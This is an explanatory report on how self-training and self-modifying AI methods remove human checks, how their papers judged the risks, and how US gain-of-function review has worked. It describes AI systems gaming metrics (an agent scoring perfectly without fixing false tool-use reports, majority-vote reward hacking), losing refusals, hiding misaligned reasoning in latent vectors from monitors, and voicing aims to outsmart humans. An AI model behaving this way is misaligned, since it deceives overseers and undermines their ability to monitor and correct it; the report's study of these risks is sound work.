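The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code to refusing one. On a test with over 21,000 requests, the four models' rates of safe answers fell by about 6 to 9 percentage points. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing the model every ten, and found that its safety declined gradually. They point out that this kind of decline occurs even when the tasks a model writes for itself contain nothing explicitly harmful.

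The decline in refusals is well documented, but its cause is unclear because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of self-written tasks from the effect of more training on code. Earlier research suggests that safety training is often shallow and wears off easily, so a model trained for just as long on human-written coding problems might also have stopped refusing. Finding out would require training both versions and comparing them.

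Refusing harmful requests is also mainly a protection against misuse, which is separate from oversight. The result bears on oversight because the models' refusals fell while their coding and maths scores rose. Nothing in the training method would have revealed the drop in refusals, so finding it took a separate test. In one model, the rate of safe answers fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, and an extra round of safety training recovered much of the loss, raising it to 62.75%.

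### Readable reasoning

Language models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. People and monitoring programs can check these steps for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Monitorability means how well someone can detect a certain behaviour from what a model writes. It is far from perfect, since models sometimes rely on a clue in the question without mentioning it.

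*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that replaces the written steps. To choose its next word, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector. It normally turns this vector into a word and reads the word back in. Coconut skips the word and feeds the vector straight back into the model. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it would by choosing a word.

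The training begins with solutions written out in words. If a school maths problem takes three steps to solve, the model first learns to write all three. Then two vectors replace the first step, two more replace the second, and two more replace the third, leaving only the answer in words. Training rewards the model for getting the remaining text right, so the vectors don't have to mean the same as the steps they replaced.

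Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small and already old model. On school maths problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for no reasoning. On logic puzzles that require planning, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Most of the gain on the puzzles may not have come from the vectors, because a version trained through the same stages, but with no vectors to replace the deleted steps, scored 95.5%.

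If a model writes out its reasoning and gets a maths problem wrong, a reader can look for the mistaken step. Coconut reasons in vectors instead of words, so the reader has only numbers to inspect. But when Hao and colleagues translated the first vector back into words, it often matched an intermediate result in the calculation.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues in its impact statement that this kind of reasoning is harmful. Developers and auditors lose something they could inspect and filter, and unreliable tools for interpreting the vectors could lead them to watch for the wrong signs. The statement would reach at least the third grade of foresight because it explains how oversight weakens, but the paper analyses models of this kind and doesn't propose a new one.

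*Ulterior Motives* (2026) shows experimentally that the danger is possible. Its Coconut-style models gave morally acceptable answers more than 91% of the time in a condition where their internal reasoning was misaligned. The researchers set up these conditions, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen on its own. It is somewhat reassuring that a simple detector trained on the models' reasoning vectors could identify the misaligned reasoning without anyone translating it into words.

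In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning directly. They added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to questions and recorded when a hint changed the model's answer. Monitors then had to determine, from the model's response or its internal activity, whether the model had relied on the hint.

How well monitors worked depended less on whether the model reasoned in words than on the type of task and how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. On maths problems, monitors that read the written steps did well, because the model's answer often didn't follow from them. Reading the steps helped less on common-sense questions, where many explanations can fit the same answer. The most consistent monitor examined only the model's internal activity while the model produced its answer, and it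 worked for models that reasoned in words, in vectors or not at all.

This is good evidence that vectors don't automatically make a model impossible to monitor. But the models had only about one billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to follow hints. The detector also needed labelled examples of the behaviour, so someone had to know in advance what to look for. People who read ordinary sentences can notice things they weren't looking for, as Zhao and colleagues did when they came across worrying passages in the written reasoning of a Llama-based Absolute Zero model. Customers who can't see a model's internals also can't use such a detector.

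Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody adopts Coconut. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on how long people can rely on reading it. The paper describes three ways monitoring can fail: the text can leave out relevant information, the text can be hard to understand, or the monitor can misjudge clear text. It also reports that training made models easier to monitor in several settings. It is still unknown whether the improvement survives further training.

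### The human developer

A coding agent is a language model and the ordinary software around it, such as its instructions, tools and the procedure it follows. Developers usually write and improve that software, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent does this work.

Their system keeps an archive of agents, starting with a single simple one. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks. It adds the new version to the archive if that version runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a much better one.

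After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On a second test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and began making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

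Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language model fixed and didn't let the agents edit the rules for picking and keeping agents. They ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and recorded every change in the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for self-modification editable too.

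People can inspect what the Darwin Gödel Machine has done, but nobody has to approve a change before the next agent builds on it. A developer who edits an agent knows what the edit is for and may realise that it weakens a safeguard, but a coding score would not show this.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues' language model sometimes reported using a tool when it hadn't, so they set the system to reduce these false reports, scoring it from 0 to 2. One agent scored 1.67 by fixing many of the false reports. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by gaming the measure without solving the problem, so anyone choosing by score would have picked the wrong agent. The gaming was discovered only because someone checked the record of code changes.

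Reading the code isn't always enough to catch a safety problem. Shao and colleagues tested AFlow, a method that automatically redesigns an agent's workflow to raise its coding score. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless, since it just made three attempts at each task and chose the best. But the step that chose the best attempt favoured detailed answers, and for a malicious request the most detailed answer can be the most harmful. A human developer might well have approved this design, or even thought of it first. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Shao and colleagues didn't test, came up with a similar change.

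An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its code when it stores lessons from past tasks. One coding agent in the same study initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code, but 54.4% after three rounds of collecting such lessons. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as reference material rather than rules, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent that recorded its customers' ratings and tried to raise them. Its safety was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, but the ratings would have given its owner no reason to worry.

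*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that had improved themselves with otherwise similar agents that hadn't. The self-improving agents completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%) but also had more safety failures, with 1,105 in 3,435 attempts (32%) against 833 in 3,435 (24%). This comparison is stronger evidence that self-improvement itself caused the extra failures than a test of self-improving agents alone would be. The cases came from a stress test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary use. The researchers also reduced the failures by monitoring the agents' reasoning, which would be much harder if the agents reasoned in vectors.

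## What did the authors of these methods say about the risk?

Other researchers found most of these failures months or years after the methods appeared. The inventors couldn't have known those results in advance, but they knew which check their method removed and could have discussed it in the paper.

### The papers and their grades

This comparison covers papers whose method removes at least one of the four outside checks: human ratings, human-written tasks or answers, readable reasoning, and the human developer. Each paper either appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR or includes a completed checklist from one of those conferences. Each grade uses the four-grade scale and is based on the best passage in the paper's impact statement, checklist or any discussion of limitations.

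The set contains six papers. ICML published three of them in 2024, including Yuan and colleagues' paper on their self-rewarding method. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead of people to rate answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer reference answers to those it wrote in the previous round.

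NeurIPS published two more papers in 2025, *Absolute Zero* by Zhao and colleagues and *TTRL* by Zuo and colleagues. *TTRL* trained a model on questions without known answers by rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. The sixth and newest paper, *MLE Agents* by Li, Liang and Raj (2026), describes AI agents at Meta that improve a search system by rewriting its code, and it includes a completed NeurIPS checklist.

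| Paper | Check removed | What the authors wrote about risk | Where | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human ratings | An AI judge can pass on its biases, and training may amplify them | Impact statement | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Human ratings | No harm; doing without human ratings is a benefit | Impact statement | 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human ratings | The model might learn to game its own scores; safety tests are still to come | Limitations | 3 |
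| Zuo and colleagues | Human-written answers | Training can fail with poor settings or too little prior knowledge | Limitations and an analysis of failures | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Human-written tasks and answers | The method still needs oversight, and they did not address how to manage it safely | Discussion | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Human developer | Five risks, which they say they have not discussed concretely | Checklist | 2 |

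*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses ICML's ready-made impact statement nearly word for word, so its statement gets the lowest grade. The paper is a preprint and is not in the table because it has no confirmed conference.

Six hand-picked papers can't show how common any grade is in the field, and another grader might disagree with some of these grades. The set leaves out Coconut, so it includes no method that removes readable reasoning. It also leaves out the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a model writes its own training material. The grades for Yuan et al., Zuo et al. and Zhao et al. are based on preprints. A conference version can add an impact statement or a checklist, so those three grades may be too low.

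### Human supervision as a bottleneck

Chen and colleagues mention no harms in their impact statement. They present the ability to improve language models "without the requirement for human preference annotations" as a contribution to the field. They add that SPIN's synthetic data could help train other models, and end by citing the "transformative potential" of this kind of training.

In principle, SPIN gives up less supervision than this suggests. It trains the model to match a fixed set of reference answers, and Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training converges only when the model's answers match them. If people wrote the references, people would still decide what a good answer looks like. In one example from the paper, the model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel, and it first made up exact percentages, such as 55% by car. After a round of SPIN, it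 described the options without figures, as the reference answer did.

The experiments used less human input than the theory allows for. The reference answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, yet the paper's limitations section describes the target data as "generated by humans". Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a method that learns from preferences between answers, and those preferences came from GPT-4. Someone who read only the impact statement would assume that SPIN had made human raters unnecessary, when the comparison method already used GPT-4 in their place.

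Chen and colleagues see human data as a ceiling on performance, and suggest a changing target that might take models to a superhuman level. Yuan and colleagues similarly open their paper by arguing that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, while human ratings may be limited by human ability. In *R-Zero*, an ICLR paper on a model that generates its own training data, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on human-made tasks and labels a "fundamental bottleneck".

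This argument has some force, because when a maths problem is too hard for the raters, their ratings are partly guesswork and dropping them loses little. But human ratings also make somebody read what the model writes, and a better training signal can replace the ratings without replacing that reading. Authors who think only about training will describe the end of human rating as the removal of an obstacle, which may be why they list the loss under benefits.

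### Two warnings about AI judges

Lee and colleagues also present cheaper feedback as a benefit. They estimate that ratings from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ratings, which makes training more accessible to developers. But they warn that the language model's biases can pass into its ratings, and that training on those ratings may amplify the biases, "inadvertently misaligning models".

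An AI judge might slightly prefer answers that assume a nurse is a woman. Each rating shifts only a little, but the trained model learns whatever the ratings have in common, so it may make the assumption more often than the judge would. Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they say trained human experts should remain the gold standard. Their statement meets the third grade because it explains how errors spread once an AI judge replaces people. Their other warning, that cheaper training could help people produce misinformation or abuse, is generic.

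Lee and colleagues had some evidence about how far to trust their judges. The largest agreed with human preferences on summaries 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%. An earlier study had estimated that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time on the same kind of data, so on average the largest judge was about as good as a typical person. But a single judge repeats its own mistakes, whereas mistakes made by different people partly cancel out.

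They also had people compare the trained models' answers. The grade stays at three rather than four because the raters only chose the answer they preferred, and nobody measured whether particular biases had passed from the judge to the trained model. Lee and colleagues did find one odd habit by reading the summaries themselves. Several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original text had not asked this, even implicitly. In a follow-up, people ranked 70 examples without knowing which method had produced them. The rankings showed no significant difference in quality between AI and human feedback, but an average score can easily miss a quirk like this one.

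Yuan and colleagues gave a more tentative warning. They left open whether reward hacking could happen in their method. They also pointed out that one language model supplied the training scores and another, GPT-4, judged some of the results, and said this might need more analysis than they had provided.

This could reasonably earn anything from a two to a four, but a three seems fairest. A strict grader could object that the researchers only ask whether reward hacking occurs. A lenient one could point out that they brought human judges back in. For 50 instructions, three of the researchers compared each answer from each stage of training with a baseline model's answer, without knowing which was which. Their majority verdicts agreed with GPT-4 that the model was improving. This is close to the test in the sample sentence for a four, but they used it to confirm the gains and left reward hacking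 and safety evaluation for later.

### Alarms in Absolute Zero

In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues list "Safety alarms ringing" among the main findings. A version of Absolute Zero based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In the example they print, the output describes the aim as outsmarting both intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

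The passage is hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such reasoning appeared, or whether the original Llama model wrote similar things before this training. The model may have picked up the phrase from science fiction in its earlier training data, in which case the new method had little to do with it.

Zhao and colleagues' discussion of limitations is more useful. They acknowledge that they did not address how to manage a system of self-improving parts safely, and add that Absolute Zero reduces the need for people to choose tasks but "still necessitates oversight". This reaches the third grade because it connects people's smaller role in choosing tasks with the need for another check, although they say little about what people might miss. They report no test of the risk and leave it to future research.

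The abstract mentions none of this. It presents reliance on human supervision as the problem and Absolute Zero as the solution. Soon after the warning, the paper ends with the hope that such methods will "finally free reasoning models from the constraints of human-curated data". Wanting less human input is consistent with wanting more oversight, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain where the oversight would come from.

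In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues report two more observations that bear on oversight, though they treat them as engineering details. Some of the programs that the model wrote as tasks had comments explaining the code, and some contained variables that gave away the answer. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the comments or the variables, so they kept both.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model uses comments to leave itself hints when it proposes a task, which makes some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. This may be harmless or even helpful. But they know about the hints only because they looked at the tasks, and the training works without anyone looking. An impact statement could have used this as an example of what people might overlook when a model sets its own tasks.

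### An honest "no"

Li and colleagues answer "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question on whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts. They explain that they have covered benefits but have not yet discussed risks as concretely, and they name five risks.

This answer gets a two on the four-grade scale because it names harms without explaining how they would come about. It is still more informative than many "yes" answers, because the reader learns exactly which discussion is missing and can look for the evidence elsewhere in the paper, where much of it appears.

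| Risk named in the checklist | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Reward misspecification, or optimising the wrong measure | An early version's measure gave too much credit for results that were trivial to predict and did not track the effect on users, so engineers replaced it |
| Adaptive overfitting, or fitting a test by trying many versions on it | The agents scored 1,097 candidate changes on fixed test sets and kept 325; the final model also did better with real users |
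| Unsafe model changes | No danger, but the new model displayed results more slowly |
| Increased use of computing power | About 360,000 GPU-hours in 31 days |
| Unequal effects on different users | Nothing |

The slower display shows why the missing discussion matters. The agents' model raised search volume by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points). Nobody had told the agents to consider speed, and Li and colleagues observe that an agent optimising only for quality "does not surface such trade-offs on its own". People found the slowdown through a separate online test that measured speed. If the paper's account of this were in its impact section, it would probably deserve a four, because it explains what an agent can fail to show its developers and describes a check that caught the problem.

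In that section, titled "Broader Impact", Li and colleagues describe the engineer's new role as a promotion. Agents write and test the changes while people set the objective, diagnose failures and decide what to deploy, which takes "deeper domain expertise, not less". Li and colleagues recommend logging every experiment, testing agents' results independently and holding people accountable, and they did much of this themselves. Engineers reviewed the final set of changes, and the system recorded each change and its result. But engineers usually gain expertise by making changes and seeing them fail. If agents take over that work, the next generation of reviewers may know the system less well, which Li and colleagues don't discuss in the section.

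### Comparing the warnings with what happened

Zhao and colleagues were right that Absolute Zero still needs oversight, but others found a different problem from the one they described. Shao and colleagues tested four of the published models, and all four had become less likely to respond safely to harmful requests. These were Qwen models, not the Llama model with the worrying reasoning, and the tests gave no sign that they were planning to outsmart anyone.

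Zhao and colleagues did not mention refusals. Their readers could have anticipated the problem, because earlier research had suggested that further training can weaken the effects of safety training. To its credit, the team published its code, models and logs. Nobody outside the team could have run those tests without the models.

The worry that Yuan and colleagues had about reward hacking has also held up fairly well. Later experiments showed that models can collapse when they reward their own most common answer. A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), examines a simplified version of self-reward in which an answer's score depends only on how likely the model was to write it:

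Reward = log(probability that the model gives this answer)

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.20 and another with probability 0.05, the first scores higher by log 4, or about 1.39, whether or not it is true. Nothing outside the model enters the score, and the paper calls such a training loop "entirely self-contained". The paper also offers theoretical guarantees that this kind of training can work. Yuan and colleagues' method uses written judgements instead, and it remains unclear how often those are wrong on open-ended questions.

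Yuan and colleagues also hoped that a model might become safer as it became a better judge, because it could catch problems in later rounds that it had missed in earlier ones. The falling refusal rates of the Absolute Zero models suggest that safety won't improve by itself as other skills do, but they don't refute this hope, since nobody had asked those models to judge safety.

The bias that Lee and colleagues warned about is still an open question. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), names two key questions about AI judges: how well they match human judgement, and how their bias affects the model that learns from them. It also describes newer work that combines many AI ratings with a small number of good human ones. This resembles the remedy Lee and colleagues proposed for high-stakes fields, so researchers evidently took the problem seriously.

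Zuo and colleagues left out the most important risk, which later experiments demonstrated: a model can win a majority vote by giving the same wrong answer every time. They did acknowledge that training could collapse, but blamed this mainly on poor settings and on questions too hard for the model. They also wrote that majority voting "mitigates reward hacking", and it does remove the separate reward model that the trained model could otherwise exploit.

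Zuo and colleagues' own data contain a hint of this. On a set of hard competition problems, the answer that won the vote was correct only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 8, and a model answers 5 in three of ten attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other seven. The vote picks 5. The seven other answers correctly get no reward, so 70% of the rewards are correct, but training encourages only the wrong answer 5.

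The luck also depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If the model later gives the wrong answer 5 in nine out of ten attempts, only 10% of the rewards are correct. In the run that Zuo and colleagues analysed, the share of correct rewards stayed above 75%, so they had no direct evidence of this problem. It was still foreseeable, because a careful reader could have worked it out from the method's description. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites seven later papers that try to make these self-made labels more reliable.

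Zuo and colleagues also missed a risk of training a model on the questions it receives in use. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a model's behaviour depends strongly on what those questions contain. The people who ask the questions therefore help to train the model, whether they mean to or not. Zuo and colleagues suggest extending the method to data that arrives continuously, but their list of limitations does not mention who would monitor what the model learns from it.

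No study described here found an Absolute Zero model acting on the kind of reasoning that alarmed its creators, or found people using cheap AI feedback to train models for misinformation or abuse, as Lee and colleagues feared. This is not very reassuring, because the later studies mostly measured test scores, refusals and whether training collapsed, and would probably have missed both harms.

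## How is gain-of-function research reviewed, and what has the review caught?

The inventors of new training methods mostly judge the risks themselves, after the experiments are over. Biologists in the United States have argued for more than twenty years about whether that is enough for research on dangerous pathogens. Since 2012, the government has tried several ways of intervening earlier.

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to test vaccines and drugs. But the new strain could escape from the laboratory, and the research is dual-use because somebody could follow the published method to make a weapon.

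Anyone designing a review system for such work has to decide which research needs review (the trigger), who reviews it, at what point in the project, and what happens to people who don't comply.

### Experiments of concern

In 2001, a team in Australia added a gene from the mouse immune system to mousepox, trying to make a virus that would control mouse pests by sterilising them. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. This raised the concern that someone could try the same change in smallpox.

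Worries of this kind led the US National Research Council to convene a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen resist drugs. The committee wanted university biosafety committees, which already reviewed genetic engineering, to review these experiments before they began. It also asked journals to screen what they published. The government created the advisory board that the committee had proposed, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but left the reviews voluntary.

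Seven years later, two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin, both with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died of it.

The advisory board saw the work only after the teams had written it up for *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, the board reversed that recommendation, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

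By then the board had little left to decide, because the viruses existed and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The researchers did more than the board to slow the research. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists working on H5N1 voluntarily paused their work until January 2013, the month before the government published new rules for them.

### Fifteen agents, seven effects

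The first binding policy, issued in March 2012, required federal agencies to search the research they funded for dual-use work. A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for finding it. Both policies covered research that met three conditions. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus or highly pathogenic bird flu. It had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, most of them similar to those on the Fink committee's list. And reviewers had to conclude that somebody could directly misapply the results to do serious harm.

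Under the 2014 policy, investigators who worked with a listed agent had to notify a review committee at their institution, which decided whether the work was of concern. If it was, the committee and the funder agreed on a plan to limit the risk. An institution that ignored the rules could lose federal funding.

A list of agents is easy to use because scientists know whether they are working with anthrax, but it exempts experiments on any unlisted agent, however alarming. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 listed agents, so the policy would not have covered a laboratory that made either one more contagious.

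In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. The decision followed safety lapses at federal laboratories, including a possible anthrax exposure. It affected about twenty projects at first, and NIH later exempted some of them.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The framework required NIH to refer a proposal to a department panel before funding it if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term covered pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, and that an experiment had made more contagious or deadly.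 Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

P3CO had no list of agents, but it set a high threshold for which research it covered. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the Covid-19 pandemic strengthened the case for covering more viruses, since a virus can do enormous damage while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infects. The advisory board began discussing reforms in January 2020, then put them aside to work on the pandemic.

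Those discussions led to the May 2024 policy, which merged the dual-use rules and P3CO, according to NIH's notice to researchers. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. They quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, who gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

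Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office took more than 14 months. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

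| Stage | Trigger | Judge | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Seven kinds of experiment | University biosafety committees, then journals | Before the work and at publication | None |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 agents, seven effects and a risk of direct misuse | Institution and funder | At funding and during the project | Loss of federal funding |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Flu, SARS or MERS viruses expected to become more dangerous | Funder | Before new funding | No new money |
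| P3CO, 2017 | Expected creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Department panel, which advises the funder | Before funding | Refusal or conditions |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents and effects, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Institution and funder, with a department review for the riskiest work | From the proposal onward | Loss of federal funding |
| Executive order, 2025 | A broad definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | Funder | Immediately, even in mid-project | Suspension, and up to five years without federal funding |
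| 2026 policy | Any agent, seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | Investigator, institution, funder and one national board | Before the proposal and continuously | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more |

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal money for work on a biological agent if the work aims at one of the outcomes below, produces one or runs a substantial risk of doing so, and if it could also have significant negative consequences for society:

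1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules);
2. weakening a helpful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
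6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are nearly the same seven effects as in 2012, but the list of 15 agents is gone, and research that once needed a review is now ineligible for federal money. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

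The definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism, or component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, so it excludes very little microbiology. The distinction between dangerous and ordinary research therefore depends mostly on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". The examples given are trade losses in an important farm product and an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

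Suppose a team grows tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to find out which mutations help the bacteria survive. Drug developers need to know this, but the surviving bacteria are resistant to a treatment, which is the third outcome on the list. Whether the government can fund the work then depends on what might happen if the strain got out. Scientists could disagree about this, since one might argue that the laboratory is secure and the older drugs would still work, while another might argue that resistant tuberculosis is already a serious problem. They wouldn't have had to argue about this under the old list, which didn't include tuberculosis.

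A footnote softens the ban by instructing people to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. The government can also fund a middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, after a review. This research could produce one of the seven outcomes but doesn't carry a substantial risk of doing so.

An experiment counts as having the potential for an outcome only if relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that it will produce that outcome. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. So a very small chance needs no review, a moderate one needs a review, and a substantial one rules out funding, but nobody has put numbers on the boundaries. The wording is also inconsistent, because researchers in the middle category must write a risk mitigation plan, yet the definitions state that such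 a plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research" (DGOF means dangerous gain-of-function).

### Who has to do what

Before applying for funding, the investigator judges whether the work might fall into either category and has to confirm that judgement in writing. If it might, the investigator and an institutional committee analyse its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If a funder then wants to support the project, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment, including any changes to the experiments that would keep them out of the forbidden category.

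That assessment goes to a single national board, which has 90 days to make a recommendation where practicable, or 30 in an emergency or a matter of national security. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The board is officially called an "independent third-party review body", although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It is at least separate from the staff who want to fund a particular project. It must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy.

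Each year the board may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which investigators declared that their work was not of concern. If it audited the full 25% at random, a mistaken declaration would have a one in four chance of being checked that year. Earlier policies relied much more on scientists to report their own work.

Investigators must keep reassessing their work after it is funded. If it meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they have to stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An investigator or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. These penalties apply even to a "failure to recognize and report" a danger that nobody had anticipated. Under this rule, the Australian mousepox team would have had to recognise what it had made almost as soon as the mice died.

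Institutions also share the liability. New grants and contracts must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which is a condition for suing a recipient under the False Claims Act. A university therefore has a financial reason to question an investigator who says a project isn't covered by the policy, and perhaps also to discourage work that is merely hard to classify.

### Private money and computer models

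The ban covers only research with federal funding. A university that receives federal life science money must also evaluate its privately funded projects and report any of concern to its main federal funder once a year. The national board doesn't review those projects. An organisation with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though not doing so could count against it in a later grant application. The drafters acknowledge that stopping such research nationwide would take an act of Congress.

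In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus and tested the resulting virus on mice. University officials said the study fell outside the federal rules because it wasn't federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to evaluate such a study and perhaps report it, but could still go ahead with it.

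The ban also excludes purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

### What is in force

NIH was among the first agencies to act. Its notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, keeps every project NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH has issued its detailed guidance and the national board exists.

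Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October 2026 for the board and 17 November for the agencies' guidance to institutions. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP therefore expected the policy to take effect in mid-November. But another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, or until 16 January 2027, which is also the deadline for institutions to set up their committees. Paused projects have no fixed date for resuming because the suspension depends on the guidance and the board.

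Separately, NIH is rewriting the safety guidelines for genetic engineering that it first issued almost fifty years ago. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would extend the guidelines to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October.

### What review has caught

For most of this history, reviewers found very little. *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (Resnik et al., 2011) surveyed 400 journals, and 155 replied. Of those, only 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use research, and nine said they had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. Journals interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the true share with a policy may have been lower. The survey predates the H5N1 dispute, which made many editors think about the problem for the first time.

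P3CO review had a formal trigger and a government panel, but it did not find much more. In its first five years, officials referred three projects to the panel. Two continued Kawaoka's and Fouchier's flu research, which was already well known in the field, and the panel approved both.

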